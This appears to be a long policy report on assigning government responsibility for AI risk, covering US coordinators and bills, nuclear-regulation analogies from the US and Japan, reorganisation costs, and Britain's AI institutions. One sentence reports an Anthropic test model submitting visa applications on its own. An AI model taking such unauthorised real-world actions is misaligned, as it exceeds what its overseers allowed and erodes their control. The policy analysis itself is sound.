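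The cyber office had more staff and a public list of the tasks other people were responsible for. It also had steady work, because companies and agencies suffer cyberattacks every week and notice when nobody is coordinating. Years can pass without a pandemic or an attempt at nuclear terrorism, so a president can leave an office for those threats empty with little immediate consequence. AI risk resembles both the frequent threats and the rare ones. Minor incidents are now common enough to keep a coordinator busy, but handling them could take up all the time that should go to preparing for a catastrophe.

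Three posts are too few to prove any of this, and Trump's general dislike of inherited offices may partly explain the pandemic office's fate. Still, a government that wants an AI coordinator should probably give the post its own money, a say over departments' budgets, a published list of tasks with named owners and, though this is the hardest to guarantee by law, regular scheduled meetings with the head of government.

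### From an AI czar to a task force

Trump's first AI coordinator was David Sacks, a technology investor whom he appointed "AI and crypto czar" for the start of his second term. Sacks was a special government employee, a status that lets people work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. He served without Senate confirmation and remained a partner in his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures.

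Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but White House lawyers gave Sacks waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he still had stakes, directly or through his firm, in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had already questioned the arrangement and asked whether he was keeping to his 130 days. Sacks denied wrongdoing. His defenders said he had sold large holdings to take the job and that the government needed people who understood the industry.

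Both sides had a point, but a waiver is a poor way to handle conflicts of interest for someone who advises on whether to regulate an industry. The public couldn't tell whether Sacks opposed a rule because it was bad policy or because it was bad for his investments. Senate-confirmed officials normally have to agree publicly, before they start, on which assets they will sell.

Sacks stepped down as czar in March 2026, saying he had used up his days, but remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but the administration's attitude to AI risk then changed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities.

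In October, Trump gave the leading role to a group instead of a new czar. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, because he prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members.

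The task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities, and on what the federal government should be responsible for, within 120 days of adopting its charter. It did so on 15 October, so the report is due in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it also asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last is close to loss of human control, the pathway that usually no one is responsible for. But those advisers are the council that Sacks had stayed on to co-chair. In March, Trump appointed members including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies the task force is supposed to oversee.

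*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump did not say what powers the group would have. Its main instrument so far is an accord that six companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding".

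After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the leaders used firmer language, telling companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems early, while Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Yet the first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

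*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

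This is more than most coordinators achieve in two months. The task force has the president's attention, and some of its leaders have real powers in their other jobs. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Pentagon is an important customer. But the leaders hold those powers separately and for other purposes, and all four have demanding full-time jobs.

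Clayton's own post, director of national intelligence, is also partly a coordinating role. Congress created it in 2004 to make the spy agencies work together, though most of them belong to other departments. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, says this compromise left the director with "ambiguous and vague authorities" that depend on White House support. The plan promotes a political programme, but many intelligence officials would agree with this criticism. It also cites a 2004 warning by Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 11 September commission's staff, that a new agency with no institutional base would need strong authorities. An AI task force with no statute or budget of its own has even less of an institutional base.

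Congress can summon all four leaders because each holds a Senate-confirmed post, but it will find it harder to establish which of them is accountable for the task force's failures.

### The testing body in the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the US government. President Joe Biden's administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency in the Commerce Department. It got its present name in June 2025, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported at the time.

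CAISI has no power to make a developer submit a model. It works through voluntary agreements, the earliest with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary could reorganise it or close it. A draft law of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have made it permanent, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

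Legal authority to require testing would not be enough without the staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank reviewing a proposal to make testing a condition of release, pointed out that such a requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If the centre has too few staff to keep up with new models, it has to approve some without adequate testing or delay safe ones. The institute also questioned whether private assessors should do the work, since there are only about five leading developers and government testing might be faster and more independent.

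### The security agencies

The military and the intelligence agencies have many written duties on AI, mostly about their own use of it. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that replaced one of Biden's. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. The new memorandum assigns tasks with deadlines to the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence, the NSA and the government's budget and personnel offices. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that systems in use must be controllable and that agencies must preserve clear lines of accountability. So if a military AI system goes wrong, a named official should have to answer for it. The memorandum would help much less if a company lost control of a model it hadn't sold to anyone.

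The nearest thing to a legal duty on transformative AI is in the defence law for the 2026 fiscal year. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* creates a steering committee to prepare the Pentagon for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including how to evaluate them, govern them and reduce their risks. Its co-chairs are suitably senior: the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Few governments have told anyone to plan for systems that don't exist yet. But the committee is responsible only for the Defense Department. A 2022 law on global catastrophic risks requires civilian officials to assess AI among other dangers, but gives them no authority over developers.

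### Three bills before Congress

None of these bodies has a general legal power to stop a dangerous commercial model. In December 2026 members of Congress had three serious proposals to create such a power, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

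| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards |
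| Who would answer for a bad release | Mainly the developer and its verifier; Commerce for failing to block it | Commerce, for approving it, and the verifier | The commerce secretary, for the standards, the testing and the decision not to block |

The last row is an inference from how the bills divide the work. If a model that passed its tests later helped someone cause an epidemic, the commerce secretary could tell Congress under the FRONTIER Act that the law had set no standard the model had to meet. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would have approved the release, but officials could say they had relied on a verifier's report. The secretary would have the fewest excuses under the SAFE AI Act, because the government's own evaluators would have tested the model. That act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

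The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, with six sponsors in July, three from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version had stricter requirements for larger developers and covered risk management, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured it, the bill also allowed for the suspension of a model's development or deployment.

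The July version of the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats, including Beyer and Jacobs, considered this unacceptable. Bullock had objected similarly to the Great American AI Act, the larger draft from which the bill came. He thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. Trahan's revised bill, like the other two, leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte no longer sponsors it. The change helps accountability because state officials could still act if the Commerce Department did nothing.

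The MONITOR Act's licensing system may be less radical than it sounds. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the Act would replace informal pressure with a decision that a named body must make under published rules and that Congress and the courts can examine.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast the most advanced models improve or the resources used to develop them, and require companies to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The act also covers models that companies use only internally, which matters because a developer could lose control of a system long before selling it. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed, but most other measures would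 take 18 months.

All three bills would give the United States something like an accountable minister, although the commerce secretary also promotes American business. Congressional committees can call the secretary to testify much more easily than they can call a White House adviser. In December 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee as lawmakers investigated whether Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China.

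The Congress that received these proposals ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, so the sponsors can expect a better reception if they try again. They will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

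## Choosing the department

The sponsors of the three American bills all chose the Commerce Department for their AI regulator. Any government that wants an accountable minister must also choose a department. That department supplies the minister's staff, legal powers and standing with the head of government. Its officials also bring habits from their earlier work, so those who have spent their careers attracting investment will see an AI company differently from those who have worked in counterterrorism.

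### Five possible hosts

The table compares the usual candidates. "Secrecy" covers both how well a department can protect secrets and how much it tends to tell the public.

| Host | Powers | Expertise | Access to the head of government | Secrecy | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of government | Can call departments together and settle disputes; few legal powers over companies | Generalists, with some borrowed specialists | The best | Good at keeping secrets | Towards whatever the leader cares about this month |
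| Science or industry ministry | Research money, company and product law | The best on the technology and the firms | Middling | Used to working in the open; weaker on intelligence | Towards growth and investment |
| Interior or security ministry | Police, counter-terrorism and often emergency powers | Strong on attackers, weak on how AI works | Good | Very good at keeping secrets; tells the public little | Towards looking for a human enemy |
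| Emergency agency | Coordination once a crisis starts | Planning, exercises and supplies | Poor in quiet times | Moderate | Towards response over prevention |
| New ministry | Whatever parliament gives it | Has to recruit | Depends on the minister's rank | Has to build secure systems | Towards proving that it is needed |

The centre of government is strongest when several departments have to act together, but weaker at long technical projects. Dunlop writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that Britain's Government Digital Service struggled to modernise public services when it was part of the Cabinet Office. The centre also drops work when a bigger crisis arrives, as Britain's did with pandemic planning during Brexit.

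A science or industry ministry usually knows the AI companies already and often houses the government's testing body, but its minister may have little influence with colleagues. Dunlop thought Britain was wrong to abolish its science and technology department in July 2026, but conceded that the department had at first struggled to influence the rest of government.

An interior ministry has a senior minister, secure offices and staff who can respond at night. It would be well suited to handling the risk of AI-assisted terrorism, but less suited to loss of control, where there may be no culprit to find. Its security clearance requirements would exclude some foreign researchers whom a testing body might want to hire. Because it controls the police, it is also poorly placed to guard against a seizure of power.

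Emergency agencies know how to run exercises and keep supplies moving, which makes them useful to an accountable minister. But they seldom have their own cabinet minister or deal with companies before something goes wrong. A new ministry could have a clear duty from its first day, but it would start with few staff, and existing departments would be reluctant to give up their powers to it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

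The science or industry ministry is the easiest choice. The main objection is that the same people would both promote and police AI. The United States tried this arrangement with nuclear power. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a programme that was then almost entirely military. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC to keep making weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) judge in the official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, that these duties were in many ways inseparable, yet incompatible within one agency.

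The arrangement was reasonable in 1954. The government had held a near-monopoly on the technology, so most of the people who understood reactors worked for it or its contractors. American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would win a race to build civilian reactors, and electricity companies were hesitating over the cost. Officials knew that a bad accident could destroy the new industry, so they had a commercial reason to care about safety. They also feared that regulation could stifle the industry, and Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

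The two aims conflicted within two years. In January 1956 a group of companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a new type, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the AEC granted a construction permit anyway. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) add in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the AEC's chairman had promised to attend the groundbreaking ceremony before his staff finished their review. Some years later, after the plant reached full power, a cooling fault melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, and Longstreth and colleagues reject the popular claim that the country almost lost Detroit. Even so, a chairman's promise to attend a groundbreaking makes it awkward for staff to refuse the permit.

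By the late 1960s the bias also affected which dangers the AEC would regulate. Nuclear plants released warm water that could harm fish, and critics wanted the AEC to make the plants cool it first. The AEC replied that it had legal authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. But the AEC also opposed bills to widen that authority unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. That argument might be fair from an energy ministry, but it is odd from a safety regulator. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

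The AEC was losing public trust even when it was careful. In June 1971 it proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from power plants by a factor of about 100, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. Walker and Wellock point out that the AEC's regulatory staff had imposed many requirements over the industry's protests and received little credit for them.

James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman that summer, told industry groups in October 1971 that promoting nuclear power had been justified while the industry was getting started. Now that it was approaching maturity, he said, the AEC should act mainly as "a referee serving the public interest". The controversies continued, and Congress abolished the AEC three years later.

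Slow licensing was another reason for the split, besides distrust. The average wait for a construction licence had grown from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, and after the oil embargo of 1973 President Richard Nixon wanted an agency that could license reactors faster. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed on separating the two duties. President Gerald Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. The NRC took over safety the following January, and a separate agency took over development and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

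The split did not immediately change how people worked. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in important NRC offices below the top. The NRC then became much stricter and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. By the 1990s the complaint was that the NRC was too strict, and in 1998 a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it adopted more flexible rules based on risk.

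The separation is not permanent, either. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a wholesale revision of its regulations, and in June he fired Christopher Hanson, the first sitting commissioner ever to be fired, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Longstreth and colleagues want more reactors and faster licensing, but they warn that overcorrecting could make the industry lose the public confidence it depends on.

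A separate regulator therefore can't withstand a determined president and Congress, but anyone who wants to weaken it has to pass a law, sign an order or sack somebody, and the public can see all of these. In the AEC, by contrast, the same five commissioners could trade safety against growth whenever they considered a permit.

### Japan's regulator moves out

Until after Japan's worst nuclear accident, its nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. Japan seemed to have a backup, because a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, oversaw NISA from the Cabinet Office (World Nuclear News, *New Japanese regulator takes over*).

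On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the fuel in three reactors overheated and melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, with legal authority to demand documents. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) interviewed 1,167 people and concluded that the accident was "manmade".

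It found that NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cause a total loss of electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk but gave it no specific instructions. NISA had told operators that they need not consider a complete blackout because the probability was small, and then asked them to write a report justifying this. TEPCO also postponed the deadline for an earthquake safety review from June 2009 to January 2016 on its own authority. The Nuclear Safety Commission went along with the delays, so the second body added little protection.

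The inquiry called the regulators' independence from politicians, operators and the promoting ministries "a mockery". It said NISA's position inside METI had made matters worse, but it also blamed a lack of expertise, which had led to regulatory capture, where the regulator came to serve the companies it was supposed to control.

*Lessons From Fukushima* compared four investigations and found that they differed in some interpretations and in how severely they criticised those involved. But the Diet's inquiry shared its concern about METI with an earlier government report, which drew attention to NISA's position in June 2011, according to The Japan Times' *time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011).

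Japan's government first proposed a new nuclear regulator under the environment ministry, in a bill of January 2012. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY2012 Annual Report* describes how members of the Diet wanted a more independent regulator and replaced the bill with their own. The law they passed that June kept the environment ministry as the formal host but let the authority's chairman and four commissioners use their powers without the minister's supervision. The authority opened on 19 September 2012. It brought together work on safety, security and radiation that had been spread across several ministries, and had 473 staff by the following March.

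METI still promotes nuclear power but no longer decides whether reactors are safe. In June 2026 it proposed targets for replacing up to five reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026).

The Diet's inquiry warned that renaming institutions would not solve the problem, and some of its detailed proposals are as useful as the move itself. It wanted the new regulator to keep and publish minutes of its meetings with operators, politicians and promoting bodies. It also wanted a "no-return rule" without exceptions, which would stop officials from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. Officials who expect to work at METI next have a strong reason not to annoy it. Japan adopted such a rule, and in July 2026 Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, published an editorial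 against loosening it.

If the regulator is independent in this way, the AI minister can't direct it and so can't fairly be held responsible for its individual decisions. A government could instead hold the minister responsible for ensuring that the regulator has enough money, staff and legal power, and have the head of the regulator explain its decisions to a parliamentary committee.

### The case for leaving safety with the promoters

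Government departments that promote a technology have the technical knowledge needed to regulate it. People suggested separate agencies to promote and regulate nuclear power soon after the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but the idea seemed premature while the industry barely existed. AI specialists are few and expensive, and a science ministry may have recruited most of those in government. If a new safety ministry hires them away, the science ministry will understand less about the technology it promotes, and if it doesn't, the safety ministry will have to rely on the companies' own explanations.

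Departments that promote the AI industry also have contacts in it, and they have influence because they award contracts and permits. A safety minister with neither, and with no power to compel anyone, may learn about a dangerous model from the press. Colleagues may also ignore such a minister, because departments that only object tend to be consulted after the important decisions have been made.

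Japan's experience weakens the argument about knowledge. NISA was inside the promoting ministry and still lacked expertise. Its close contact with the industry mainly gave the operators a chance to delay new rules. A regulator needs good staff and a legal right to inspect, and it can have both without sharing a minister with the promoters.

A separate regulator can also still cooperate with industry. After the senator's threat in 1998, the NRC spent two years developing a new inspection system with the industry and tested it at eight reactors. The system graded problems by their importance to safety. It was praised by the industry and by a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC.

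The concern that a separate safety minister would be ignored is harder to dismiss. Such a minister needs the power to demand information and to stop a release. If parliament won't grant those powers, the industry minister's informal influence may protect the public better for now. The government can still give safety staff their own chain of command, let their chief write directly to the industry minister, and publish the advice after a set period.

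The cabinet wants both growth and safety, so someone in government will have to weigh one against the other however responsibility is assigned. If one ministry is responsible for both, a middle-ranking official may settle a conflict before any minister hears of it. Dividing them between two ministries makes the dispute more likely to reach cabinet, where the prime minister has to choose.

### What reorganising costs

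A machinery of government change is a reorganisation that moves functions between departments, or creates or abolishes a department. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments*, a 2019 study by Tim Durrant and Gemma Tetlow, put the direct cost of a new British department at £15 million or more. Lost productivity could add as much as £34 million.

Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, reports that the second figure assumes a fifth of the staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months. That is 0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12, or about 3.3 per cent of a year's staff costs. The £34 million is for a large business and energy department created in 2016. An AI ministry with 500 staff costing £80,000 each would lose only about £1.3 million this way, though it would still need offices, computers and a personnel system. The assumptions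 are deliberately cautious judgements rather than measurements, and Dunton noted in Civil Service World that these changes can take much longer than ten months.

Bringing salaries into line can cost far more than setting up a department. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 from parts of two other departments cost an estimated £173 million: £9 million for setup, £24 million in lost productivity and £140 million to align employees' salaries. An AI ministry could face a smaller version of this problem if it hired specialists on high salaries to work beside ordinary officials.

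These sums are small compared with the harm an AI catastrophe could do, and the lost time matters more. A senior official who helped create the business department in 2016 told the Institute for Government that it took around two years to work properly as a single organisation. Rishi Sunak abolished it in 2023, so those two years were more than a quarter of its existence.

Some of the delay is avoidable. The Institute for Government (2019) found that officials waste time looking for fairly small amounts of money because the Treasury argues that reorganisations should cost nothing overall and refuses to provide extra. Officials have also had to open departments with little or no staff, space or equipment. According to an LSE account, the government reportedly created its energy and climate department in a single night.

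The National Audit Office (2010) counted 25 British departments created since 1980, 13 of which no longer existed. The United States had created two in the same period. The audit office found little evidence that reorganisations brought measurable benefits, partly because governments rarely define the benefits in advance.

Planning a reorganisation in advance helps. Before the 2001 merger, a committee from the two departments and the Treasury ran trials around the country and worked out how to combine their computer systems. Tony Blair then expanded a different department from the one the committee had recommended, but the preparation was still useful, and the department has lasted. Durrant and Tetlow also suggest cheaper alternatives, such as a minister or an office that two departments share. This can work quickly, as it has for Canada's AI minister, who borrows officials from the industry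 department.

### Scoring four hosts

Suppose a mid-sized parliamentary country has no leading AI developer of its own and a small testing institute in its science ministry. It wants to choose an accountable minister's department from four candidates, and leaves out the emergency agency because it has no cabinet minister. It sets five tests:

- **Speed.** Could the host do useful work within a year?
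- **Authority.** Will other departments respond to it?
- **Expertise.** Does it understand advanced AI, or could it soon hire people who do?
- **Independence.** Is it free from pressure to promote or buy AI?
- **Staying power.** Will it still be working on the risk after several changes of minister?

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). Both the scores and the weights are illustrative. A government that expects severe risk in fifteen years gives most weight to independence, while one that expects it within three years gives most weight to speed.

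| Test | Weight, 15 years | Weight, 3 years | Centre | Science and industry | Interior | New ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Authority | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Independence | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Staying power | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total, 15 years** | | | **32** | **27** | **31** | **34** |
| **Total, 3 years** | | | **39** | **34** | **33** | **24** |

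Each total is the weighted sum of a department's scores, and the highest possible total is 50. The interior ministry gets only 3 for independence because it may want to buy AI for the police. The new ministry gets only 3 for staying power because many new departments disappear.

With fifteen years to prepare, the new ministry ranks first and the science and industry ministry last. With three years, the centre of government ranks first and the new ministry last. If a new ministry takes two years to settle down, it can work effectively for thirteen years in the first case and one in the second.

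The new ministry's lead in the fifteen-year case is fragile, because it would fall behind the centre if it scored 4 for independence instead of 5. The centre's lead in the three-year case would hold after a one-point change in any single score.

A government that doesn't know how long it has can weight the two cases by their probability. If *p* is the probability that severe risk arrives within three years, the new ministry's expected lead over the centre is 2(1 − *p*) − 15*p*, or 2 − 17*p*. On these scores, the new ministry is the better choice only if *p* is below about 12 per cent. Given how soon many AI researchers expect transformative systems, a government would need good reasons to put the chance that low.

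The centre would still be a weak long-term home, because its attention shifts and it lacks specialists. The government could start there but make the safety regulator a separate legal body from the beginning, as Japan did. If the government later moves responsibility to another minister, the inspectors can keep their offices, pay and powers, and only the policy staff have to move. Parliament can also set a date to review the arrangement, so that the minister doesn't stay at the centre merely because nobody wants another reorganisation.

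## Britain's arrangements from 2023 to 2026

Britain moved its AI safety work from the centre of government to a new science ministry and back in just over three years. Ministers, auditors and parliamentary committees described each stage in public, so readers can trace who was responsible for what, and how clear those responsibilities were when officials sent the prime minister a serious warning in November 2026.

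### A taskforce becomes an institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023. It brought together science, digital and technology policy from other departments, and Dunlop calls it a rare example of a well-thought-out reorganisation. That April the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

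Reporting to the prime minister probably helped Hogarth recruit researchers and get meetings with the AI companies. This arrangement also suited a temporary body whose one urgent job was to give the government its own technical staff. In November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent part of DSIT.

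Parliament passed no law to set up the institute, which was a directorate of the department with no separate legal existence. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, therefore didn't need a vote to rename it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, to emphasise crime and national security. Nor did Andy Burnham need one to move it to another department in July 2026. CAISI, its American counterpart, is just as easy to move or close.

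### Two departments and no owner

The first official complaint about unclear responsibility came in the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which examined how public bodies were adopting AI but did not cover regulation of the wider economy. In March 2024 DSIT and the Cabinet Office were both responsible for AI and were drafting a strategy for the public sector. The draft did not specify which of them owned the strategy or would be accountable for carrying it out.

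The roles of the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) overlapped considerably. One Cabinet Office team set the direction for digital government, another built AI tools for departments, and DSIT wrote standards and led on innovation in public services. The National Audit Office warned that the overlap put value for money at risk. It also found that an earlier group overseeing the national AI strategy was disbanded in March 2022, and that DSIT did not set up a new board until October 2023.

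Individual projects were often better organised than the strategy, since it is easier to name an owner for a piece of software than for a subject that two departments both want to run. Of 32 public bodies already using AI, 24 always or usually had a named person accountable for each use.

Sunak's government had also named a lead AI minister in every department by March 2024, more than a year before Policy Exchange proposed a more ambitious version. These ministers were supposed to help with coordination, but appointing them did not settle which department was responsible for the strategy.

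After Labour won the election of July 2024, it moved the Cabinet Office's digital teams into DSIT. For the next two years one department was responsible for AI policy, AI safety testing and the government's digital service, which was the clearest arrangement Britain has had.

### The junior ministers and their lists

The secretary of state was accountable to Parliament for everything DSIT did, but a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks, usually handled AI day to day. The first was Viscount Camrose, minister for AI and intellectual property until July 2024. He sat in the House of Lords, so MPs could not question him in the Commons.

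Feryal Clark, an MP, followed him. The government's page for her post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, lists twelve responsibilities, including AISI, AI regulation, AI opportunities, cyber security, digital identity and the Copyright Tribunal. Kanishka Narayan, who replaced her in September 2025, had a shorter list. According to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, he was responsible for AISI, AI opportunities, online safety, semiconductors, the Intellectual Property Office and "Tech for Growth".

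Neither minister's list of responsibilities mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. Both ministers were responsible for AISI, which studies these dangers, but a minister could have met that duty by keeping the institute well funded and well staffed, even if nobody acted on its findings. AI regulation was on Clark's list but not Narayan's, so after September 2025 the junior minister responsible for AISI was no longer listed as responsible for regulation.

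Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but no such law had followed by January 2026, when peers questioned the government about superintelligent AI. Ministers still relied on existing regulators. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators dealt with some AI harms but "no single body" coordinated them. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. Regulators had laws and years of experience in those areas, so if they were leaving gaps there, they were unlikely to be covering loss of control of AI.

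### What changed in July 2026

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The UK Government published a fact sheet on 22 July setting out how DSIT's work was redistributed. The table also shows the earlier arrangements for comparison.

| Function | Early 2024 | Early 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI in public services | DSIT and Cabinet Office | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
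| AISI | DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service | Cabinet Office | DSIT | Digital and culture department |
| Online safety | DSIT | DSIT | Digital and culture department |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | DSIT | Business department |
| Screening of foreign investment | Cabinet Office | Cabinet Office | Business department |
| Cyber security policy for business | DSIT | DSIT | Not specified |

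The full names are the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government corrected the fact sheet five days after publishing it because the business department's new acronym was wrong.

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes 10 Downing Street and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and cabinet directly. The office contains the new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. The taskforce's job is to drive the government's overall AI strategy and to use AI for growth, prosperity and better public services. This differs from the purpose of Hogarth's similarly named taskforce.

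This creates a new overlap, because the taskforce drives AI strategy from the prime minister's office while the Cabinet Office is formally responsible for it. The two organisations share staff and buildings, so officials may manage well from day to day. But an MP who wants to know why the strategy neglected some danger could reasonably ask either one.

*Ministerial Appointments* (2026) is the government's list of who got which post. Narayan became minister of state for artificial intelligence, jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. He attends cabinet without being a full member. Louise Haigh, who also holds the title of First Secretary of State, became Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and took charge of the Cabinet Office. Jonathan Reynolds took the business department and Lisa Nandy the digital and culture department.

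The announcement gives Narayan's title and departments but no list of duties like the ones attached to the two junior posts. He brought some continuity because he had already spent ten months working on AI. Kyle and Liz Kendall, who had both been technology secretary, left the government, as did Lord Vallance, the science minister. Vallance went on to chair the AI Taskforce. He still sits in the Lords but no longer has a minister's duty to answer questions there about the government's AI policy.

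The Investment Security Unit, which examines foreign takeovers of sensitive companies, left the Cabinet Office for the business department just as AISI arrived. AI is one of the sectors in which some buyers must notify the government before they complete a deal, and ministers can block a purchase or attach conditions. This is one of the few strong legal powers Britain already has over AI companies.

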